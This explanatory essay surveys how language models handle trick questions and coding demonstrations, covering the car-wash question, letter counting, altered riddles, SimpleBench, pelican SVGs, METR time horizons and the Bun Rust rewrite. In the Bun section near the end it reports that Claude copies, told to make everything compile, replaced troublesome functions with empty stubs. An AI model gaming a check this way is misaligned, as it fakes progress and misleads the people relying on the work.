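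The six models that failed the car wash question also did badly when the errand was to fill the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away or replace a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, they answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The tyre question is a doubtful test because driving on a flat can ruin the wheel, and Li and colleagues' own classification of hidden requirements lists driving on a flat tyre as a mistake.

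### Prompts that fix the answer and prompts that break it

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and noticed that it answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". To find out why, Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several sets of instructions. The model was never right with no instructions, and telling it to act as an expert adviser didn't help. With a template that made it write down the situation, task, action and result, it was right 17 out of 20 times.

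The task step seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had described the task in terms of the person. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, "drive" follows easily.

The fix mostly failed inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the template to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. But when Jo placed the same template inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another. The longer instructions also told the model to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made it commit to an answer before it had reasoned. One reply began "Short answer: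 Walk.", then worked through the template and correctly noted that the car had to be there. Jo's explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of the three conditions removed only the instruction to lead with specifics.

Companies give the models in their chatbots instructions that users normally don't see. The same model can therefore pass in one product and fail in another, or give different answers in two modes of the same product. A commenter on Hacker News (2026) reported first getting the answer "drive" from Claude Opus 4.6 and then, in incognito mode, "walk". When the commenter repeated the test later, both answers were "drive".

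### Salience bias

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this kind of failure salience bias. A conspicuous detail, such as a number, leads the model to work something out and overlook an unstated condition that must hold for its answer to be useful. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, released in July 2026, consists of 1,145 requests that cannot work, padded with figures that encourage calculation. Examples include carrying water with a slotted spoon, filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. A model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan anyway.

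Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 came second at 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed and reworded the ones it passed, so the benchmark is hard by design. As with the spoiled puns, a model that always objected would get full marks.

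Many models recognised the trap but carried on regardless. GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of the cases in which it recognised the trap. When Wu and colleagues took failures of this kind and asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models could often supply it. The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but don't apply it. The check is less informative than it sounds, because the models had already recognised the trap in these cases.

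Jo's first study gives better evidence that the models have the knowledge they need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong all 20 times, but after Jo asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", it corrected itself 95% of the time. That follow-up is a strong hint, but it doesn't mention that the car must be at the car wash, so the model had to supply that fact itself. Similarly, in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, three models first said "walk" and switched after reading Claude Opus 4.6's argument that the car would stay dirty.

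### Is the question unfair?

People rarely ask a question when they have just stated the answer. Someone who wants to use a car wash presumably knows that the car has to get there, so a helpful listener might infer that the question isn't about moving the car, perhaps because it is already there. One commenter on Hacker News objected that people don't normally talk in riddles. Another argued that if over a quarter of people say "walk", the question must be more ambiguous than Opper allowed.

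The rules of conversation can also favour "drive". *The Car Wash Test*, a Substack post, appeals to the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that listeners expect speakers to mention whatever matters. If the car were somewhere unusual, the speaker would have mentioned it, so the listener should assume that the car is with its owner and in working order.

If models go wrong because they guess that the car is already at the car wash, telling them where it is should solve the problem. Jo tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set of instructions described a user called Sarah who was at home, with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The model went from 0 correct answers out of 20 to 6. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the failures, but most of them remained after Jo had removed it. (Jo put the location in the background information, and a model might give it more weight in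 the question itself.)

The models' stated reasons also count against the idea that they had misunderstood where the car was. In Opper's runs, they mostly cited the short distance, fuel and the environment. Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to that misunderstanding when it advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

Models answer better when the prompt states the requirement itself than when it states facts from which the requirement follows. Li and colleagues wrote 100 new everyday dilemmas and tested the effect of adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". Meta's Llama 4 Scout improved from 80% to 97% correct, and GPT-OSS-120B from 87% to 98%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch's cover, made almost no difference. These models could use the requirement when it was stated, but didn't reliably infer it.

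### Fresh questions and newer models

The original question has become a poor test because models may have seen the answer. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says of such viral examples, "It's been learned." The five models that were right every time in Opper's test are very unlikely to have learned the answer that way, since Opper published its results on 19 February, four days after the Mastodon post. Later answers are harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 was wrong ten times out of ten in Opper's test but said "drive" in a single run in Opper's later poll of six models, *I want to wash my car*. In another single run on Opper's site, from June 2026 or earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 said "drive" and GPT-5.5 said "walk".

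Li and colleagues' new dilemmas are better suited to the purpose. Each comes in two versions, and a hidden requirement applies in only one of them. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, replaces an object that is too heavy to carry with one that isn't. The version without the requirement shows whether a model always chooses the more cautious option, and so would tell you to drive 50 metres to the car wash just to buy a gift card.

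In July 2026 the researchers gave these pairs to ten models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but in 18% of the cases where it didn't apply, the model acted as if it did. Human raters made that mistake 10% of the time, though this figure understates their error rate a little because the researchers had kept only dilemmas on which the same raters largely agreed. All ten models assumed a requirement that didn't apply more often than they missed one that did.

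Jo never asked a question to which the right answer was "walk", so the template may have worked partly by making the model favour driving. Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, by about 4 percentage points. However, most of these models seldom missed a real requirement even without the prompts, so they had little room to improve.

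Sixteen of the dilemmas, like the car wash question, require some object to be at the destination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered these correctly every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 96% of the time, so some models could clearly handle this kind of question by mid-2026. GPT-5.4 was right only 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. GPT-6 Astra came out after these tests, and older models' results don't justify assuming that it fails.

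GPT-5.4's other scores show how narrow the weakness can be. It made almost no mistakes on the remaining four kinds of hidden requirement, such as a tool that can't do the job or a shop that doesn't offer the service. The contrast was smaller when models wrote free answers to an earlier, less carefully matched set of questions, where GPT-5.4 scored 61% on questions of the car wash type and between 74% and 99% on the other kinds. Someone who saw it recommend walking to the car wash would have been right to expect more mistakes of that form, but wrong to conclude that it can't notice unstated requirements. They would have had even less basis for judging how far it is from AGI. A correct answer would have been no better a basis, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten and nobody considers it AGI.

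## Counting letters and altered riddles

Before the car wash question, the best-known trick question for chatbots was "How many r's are in strawberry?" The answer is three, but for a long time most models answered two. Another popular trick is to change a detail in a famous riddle so the usual answer is wrong. Models have got both kinds of question wrong with equal confidence, but for different reasons. Counting letters is hard partly because of the form in which models receive words. An altered riddle gives the model all the information it needs, but the model may still repeat the memorized answer to the original.

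### How the word reaches the model

GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters. GPT-4o splits it into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024). The split also depends on capitalization and on what is next to the word. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen ways of writing "strawberry", which use 22 different tokens in total. In capitals, for example, the word becomes "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". The model has to learn how each token is spelled from whatever spelling information its training text contains.

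This doesn't make the question impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the count for a word is just the sum of the counts for its tokens:

r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

A model that had learned how many r's each token contains could answer correctly without receiving the letters separately. But people rarely write that "berry" has two r's, so the model has few chances to learn it.

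Spelling the word out first makes the task easier. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) suggests asking ChatGPT to list the letters in order and then count the r's in that list. This prompt got the right answer from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Letters written out one by one normally become separate tokens, so the model can count them individually. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, code-named Strawberry, worked through the spelling without being told to and took about 22 seconds.

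### Is the problem the letters or the counting?

Fu and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 to count how often each letter occurred in each of 10,000 randomly sampled words. GPT-4o did best, but it made at least one mistake in 17% of the words. Most of the models made mistakes in more than half of the words, although the prompt included a worked example using "strawberry". *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) used 500 words and four kinds of question. The models it tested did no better on these puzzles than on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects.

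Fu and colleagues conclude that tokens are not the main cause of the errors. The models seldom listed a letter that the word didn't contain, and most of their errors involved repeated letters. When a letter occurred twice, the error rate was about the same whether both copies were in one token or in two. This suggests trouble with counting, but a model might have learned that "berry" contains an r without learning that it contains two. The study also had nothing to compare tokens with, because the models received every word as tokens.

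Two later experiments kept the task the same but changed how the text was presented. In *See the Text* (2025), a small model that accepts both text and images counted letters correctly 58.0% of the time from tokens and 63.8% of the time from a picture of the same text. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on identical data, but gave one of them the spelling of each token as well. That model counted correctly 27.4% of the time, against 12.6% for the other, and it answered "3" to the strawberry question where the other answered "2". Neither model could reverse any of 100 words, and they typically wrote the word forwards again. The input format evidently matters, but most of the counting errors remained, so small models are also bad at counting letters they have been given.

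A model can also get a count right without counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Qwen and Gemma models overwhelmingly gave the same number, usually "1", whatever the word, and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

### The famous word and unfamiliar ones

By November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the original question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues found that small changes could still cause errors. Gemini failed when the researchers misspelled the word with an extra r and added a parenthesis, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 made similar mistakes. The researchers picked these examples from a few attempts to fool the models, so the examples don't measure how common such errors were.

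Rabe and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models on the strawberry question specifically. That is plausible, but the gap would probably exist anyway. The question has been all over the web since 2024, so recent training text contains the answer many times, whether or not anyone intended it. A misspelled word is also harder, because it splits into unusual tokens and the model may treat the extra letter as a typo. A fairer comparison would use ordinary words of the same length that split into tokens in a similar way and contain one letter three times. If a model did worse on those words than on "strawberry", it would have learned something specific to "strawberry", but only the developer could say whether that was deliberate.

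Mid-sized models still fail some spelling tasks. *SyntaxBench*, released in October 2026, tested 11 combinations of model and mode, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B with reasoning on and off. The five reasoning models averaged between 65% and 82%, and none of the 11 combinations could reliably pick out the letters between two given positions. Reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1, made no difference to Gemma4 on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and lowered Qwen3.6's score on recognising palindromes by 6.6 percentage points. These results don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do. A chatbot that can run code can also avoid the problem, since a one-line program counts letters exactly.

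### A Monty Hall problem with two doors

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You choose a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers to let you switch. Switching raises your chance of winning from one in three to two in three, because whenever your first choice is wrong, the car is behind the other closed door.

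Mind Matters' *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* describes a January 2025 test in which its writer gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 a version of the Monty Hall problem with only two doors. You choose door 1, and the host shows you a goat behind door 2. The car must be behind door 1, so the probability of winning by switching is zero. o1's response described this as "the classic Monty Hall Problem" and gave the probability as 2/3. Its working included a case in which the car was behind a nonexistent door 3.

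The extra door is strong evidence that o1 was reproducing a familiar solution. Texts that mention doors, a goat and an offer to switch nearly always go on to recommend switching, so a model trained to predict text tends to do the same. One changed number can influence the answer less than all the wording that still matches the original puzzle. Writing out the steps didn't help here because o1 had recalled the steps as well as the answer.

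### Riddles without the trick

One exchange doesn't show how often this happens. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) altered 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with different answers. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Reasoning helped, since o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong and missed only three that GPT-4o got right.

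Some of the variants are odd puzzles. In a well-known riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. The altered version takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". A multiple-choice version asks whether the river is more likely to be frozen or the dog to be bald. A model that fails to say the dog is bald in the open-ended version may have recalled the original riddle, but it may also have failed because the altered riddle is a bad one.

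Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave people and language models the same questions. They collected 30 riddles and edited each one to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six each.

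| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The overall scores were almost the same, but the models and the people made opposite mistakes. Of the models' errors on the edited riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there, much as models found puns in sentences that had none.

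The researchers also tested whether memorization caused the errors. They gave each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models recited up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorized a riddle well, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the edited version. General weakness at reasoning would make a model worse at both, so this pattern is good evidence that recall caused errors.

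The models might have been able to solve the edited riddles by reasoning, since all nine had their reasoning modes off and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right, and its score fell least between the two versions. Some of the edited questions are also strange, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?", and a model could reasonably treat them as trick questions.

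### Apple's puzzles and the dispute over them

Researchers at Apple had applied a similar method to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned word problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and changed the names and numbers, to test whether models had learned a method or only particular problems. In June 2025 several of the same researchers published a study of puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

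- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
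- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The reasoning models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

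*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the design of the tests. The most damaging objection is that Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that were impossible. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so six or more pairs could not cross in the three-person boat used in the tests. This mistake doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, and usually broke a rule after about four moves.

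Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output limits, or stopping as if they were. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so listing the moves for 13 disks would take roughly 82,000, more than the models could write. But eight disks need only about 2,600, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. He proposed that the models cut long lists short before reaching it, and cited one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly. He ran too few trials for firm conclusions, and the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recalled it.

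A model's success rate can collapse as puzzles get longer even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of making T moves without a mistake is pᵀ. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts.

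*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on ten disks. The researchers shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed in the same way, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that a failure of reasoning did not cause the collapse. However, random errors at a constant rate can't explain everything, because Shojaee and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet make its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

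Whether accumulated slips count as weak reasoning depends partly on how we define reasoning. Few people could write out 1,023 moves without an error, and we wouldn't conclude that they had failed to understand the puzzle. But a careful person would check the work or use a computer, and models can use a computer too. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), which tested different problems, frontier models solved 1% of the longest ones unaided and 88% when they could write and run code. The 88% figure is the relevant one for a definition of AGI based on getting work done, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter.

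### SimpleBench

Most trick questions become public and lose their value as tests. For this reason, SimpleBench, a benchmark of questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording, started with private questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times. In September 2024, SimpleBench was advertised as a test on which people could score over 90% and leading models less than 50%.

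That gap has since closed almost completely. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 76.4% in November 2025. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* puts Claude Fable at 81.9%, just below the human baseline of 83.7%. Newer models may have passed that baseline. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's copy of the rankings from 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified.

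The human baseline comes from only nine people, so it hardly matters whether people or models are ahead. According to Tabbit, each person answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. With that many answers, chance alone gives the average a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, and more if the nine differed much in ability. All the recent scores fall within that margin. SimpleBench therefore no longer supports the claim that ordinary people clearly beat the best models at trick questions, and the comparison is too small to show that the models clearly beat people.

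### Controlled variants

A language model can get a puzzle wrong because of the format of the input, a memorised answer, a fault in the test or weak reasoning. The answer alone seldom shows which of these is the cause, but researchers can find out by changing only one feature of the question.

| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Put spaces between the letters of a word, or show it as an image | The errors mostly disappear |
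| Memorised answer | Keep the logic of the altered puzzle but replace the familiar story | The model solves the unfamiliar version |
| Fault in the test | Check that a solution exists, and give the question to people | No solution exists, or careful people also disagree with the official answer |
| Weak reasoning | Use a new, solvable puzzle in a convenient format, and vary the number of steps | The errors remain |

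According to *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024), an altered puzzle should look like the original, need the same principle, be about as hard, and have a single answer that differs from the original's. Removing the trick from a riddle leaves it looking similar but changes the principle and the difficulty, so Fascendini and colleagues needed their human participants and memory check to interpret the models' scores.

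The two-door problem could be tested in the same way. Suppose a coin is under one of two cups, you pick the left one, and someone lifts the other to show that it is empty. If a model answers that the coin must be under the left cup but still gives 2/3 for the doors, it can do the reasoning, but a memorised answer has replaced it. Getting the cups wrong as well would show a more general problem. Mind Matters presented o1's answer as evidence that AGI had not arrived, but didn't try a version without the doors and the goat.

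## Coding demonstrations

A program is easier to check than a joke, because you can see whether it runs. Many people therefore test a new model by having it write code, often for something they can look at, such as a drawing, a game or a web page. These requests take a model a few minutes at most. In a much larger project in May 2026, a programmer used Claude to translate half a million lines of code in 11 days.

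### A unicorn and a pelican

In March 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. In one of their best-remembered tests, they asked an early, text-only version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in scientific papers. The drawing was crude but recognisable. They repeated the request over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved.

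The researchers also removed the horn from the code for one unicorn and asked GPT-4 to put it back. This was a better test than the original request to draw a unicorn, because the model had to work out from the coordinates where the head was. But outsiders couldn't repeat either test on the same version of GPT-4, because OpenAI never released it. The researchers also described their approach as subjective and informal.

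Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, made this kind of test famous. He gives nearly every new model the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a file format that stores a picture as text. One line might define a circle by its centre and radius, and another might define a curve by a string of coordinates.

Writing such a file is hard because the numbers have to fit together. Suppose the model centres the wheels at (100, 200) and (240, 200). The pedals should then be near (170, 200), with the saddle above them and a little further back, and the pelican's feet have to be on the pedals. The model writes these numbers one after another, normally without seeing the picture, and a mistake of 40 units can leave the bird floating above its bicycle. Willison (2025) adds in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that few models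 had managed even to get the shape of the bicycle right.

The prompt also seemed safe from contamination, because hardly anyone had a reason to write an SVG file of a pelican riding a bicycle. A model could have read plenty about beaks and bicycle frames, but it would have had to combine them itself.

Research at Anthropic suggests that models connect such code with what it depicts. Willison (2025) reports that the researchers examined features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts. Features for "bike", "wheels" and "mouth" became active at the parts of a pelican drawing's code that represented those things. When the researchers suppressed a "smile" feature, the model turned a smiling face into a frowning one. This is good evidence that the model isn't just reproducing numbers by rote, although it doesn't show how well the model judges distances.

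Willison (2026) calls his own test "deeply unscientific". *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, a summary of a talk by Willison, reports that he had counted 30 significant model releases in six months and had grown dissatisfied with leaderboards. A picture at least lets people see for themselves what a model produced.

One picture is a poor basis for ranking models. Willison paid $1.10 and waited more than six minutes for GPT-5 Pro to draw a squat pelican on a bicycle missing half its spokes. He thought the picture looked simpler than the one from GPT-5, a much cheaper model. The test also has no human baseline, and a person who had to type the coordinates without seeing the picture would probably draw a poor pelican too.

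### Are developers training for the pelican?

Google showed the pelican prompt in the keynote of its developer conference in May 2025, as Willison (2025) noted, so at least one AI company knew about it. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that the company trained for it. Willison argued that he would catch cheating by testing any suspiciously good model on other animals and vehicles. He also joked that his real plan was to trick AI companies into spending vast sums until one of them produced a great pelican. Steve Cosman tried to pollute the training data by publishing a collection of false "pelicans on bicycles", including a bear on a snowboard, and Willison (2026) approved of the effort.

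In July 2026, Castillo ran a much larger version of the check that Willison had proposed (*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*). He combined eight animals with six vehicles and asked seven models to draw each of the 48 combinations three times, which gave 1,008 images. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the action in each image from 1 to 5.

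Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. The famous combination of the two ranked 42nd of 48. These ranks alone don't rule out special training, since a pelican may be harder to draw than a cat, and a bicycle has more parts than a skateboard. Castillo therefore fitted a statistical model that separated each developer's general skill from the difficulty of each combination. Special training should then have shown up as an extra boost for pelicans, for bicycles or for the two together.

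He tested 21 such boosts, three for each developer. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash's boost of 0.27 points on bicycles passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 21 tests will produce about one such result by chance. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the largest boost for the exact combination, 0.35 points, but this could also be due to chance. Of all the animals on bicycles, 81% faced right, which makes it less suspicious that all 21 pelicans on bicycles did.

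The check would have missed some kinds of special training. The margins of error averaged about 0.6 points either way, so a modest boost could have gone unnoticed. The statistical model also compared each developer with the average of the seven, so if all seven had trained equally hard on pelicans riding bicycles, it would have treated the effect as part of that combination's difficulty. The results also depend on a single AI judge, which Castillo didn't compare systematically with human raters.

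A developer could also train its model on SVG drawing in general, which would improve every picture in the grid. Castillo says Google DeepMind does this openly and that his experiment can't detect it. Such training makes the model better at drawing in SVG, so it isn't cheating, but it weakens the inference from a good pelican to general ability. The pelican was interesting because nobody had prepared a model for it, which is no longer true once a developer trains its model on thousands of similar drawings.

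### From one prompt to a day's work

People often ask language models to write a playable game such as Snake from a single prompt. The web contains many versions of Snake with their source code, so a model may be reproducing code it was trained on, even though a game looks like stronger evidence than a drawing because it has to work. As with the riddles, a fairer test would change the rules, for example by making the snake shrink when it eats.

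Even writing a new game tests only part of a programmer's work. The model starts from an empty file, so its code doesn't have to fit in with anyone else's, and nobody will have to maintain it. A user who tries a program for a minute sees only what is on the screen, and a web page can look finished but lose every order customers submit. Failures can also mislead, because one misspelled name can stop an otherwise sound program. A model may fix that mistake in seconds if its harness, the software that carries out its actions, lets it run the code and read the error message.

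To find out how models do on longer jobs, the research organisation METR measures what it calls a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The calculation has three steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where reliable times are missing.
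2. The model attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.
3. The researchers fit a curve (a logistic regression) that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve has a simple form. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, then

odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

where b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

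On the original set of tasks, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at the shorter length to even at the longer one, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds by about a third. If the odds change at the same rate for other lengths, Opus 4.5 would complete a one-hour task about 71% of the time and a 20-hour task about 30% of the time. These results are consistent with both impressive demonstrations of long tasks and frequent failures on short ones.

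Horizons have grown quickly. The original paper estimated that OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that frontier models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On a new set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

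The numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones, but that the choice of tasks matters more than any of these changes. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that there are so few long tasks that solving one more can keep a new model on the trend line.

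By METR's description, a horizon of 16 hours means that a model can replace 16 hours of uninterrupted human work half the time. It doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for 16 hours, because models usually finish much faster than people do. The human times are probably longer than someone who does similar work every day would need, because the people METR timed knew less about each task. All the tasks are technical, so the horizon doesn't measure how well models do other kinds of work.

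Even so, time horizons are much better evidence about sustained work than a model coding a game of Snake, because they are based on repeated attempts at many tasks of known length, with fixed scoring.

### Developers who felt faster

The tasks in a test suite are tidier than most real work. Between February and June 2025, the same organisation ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most taking an hour or two. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools.

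The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. One of them, Domenic, who worked on a browser engine written in JavaScript, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% for the slowdown. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but the developers were clearly wrong to believe that AI had saved them time.

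This seems to conflict with o3's horizon of almost two hours, but a tool that succeeds half the time can easily waste time. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, writing prompts and checking the result takes c minutes, and the result is usable with probability p. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, then

expected time with AI = c + (1 − p)T

AI saves time only if prompting and checking take less time than the task would take by hand, multiplied by the tool's chance of success. For a one-hour task and a tool that works half the time, the break-even point is 30 minutes of prompting and checking. This calculation is simplified, because developers can often rescue part of a failed attempt, but it shows why the speed at which code appears is a poor measure of the time saved. The developers in the trial misjudged the time saved even though they were experts on their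 own projects, so a user who has just watched a model build a web page has little reason to trust their own impression.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

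The true time saving may well be larger. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helps most. METR (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up substantially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program has finished with it. Mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs, but translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code by hand was not feasible. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner,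 2026) estimates that it would have taken three engineers about a year.

He did it with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 between 3 and 14 May 2026, and published his account in July. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried it out on three of the 1,448 files.
2. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. For each copy that translated a file, two others looked for faults. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them.
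3. The Rust compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through the list.
4. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed what failed. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

This took much more than a single prompt. Early on, the copies kept disrupting each other's work. When Sumner told them to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. He noticed and changed the instructions. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

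The test suite is the main reason to believe the translation worked. It makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript rather than Zig, it could test both versions in the same way. But Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of new code that people hadn't reviewed.

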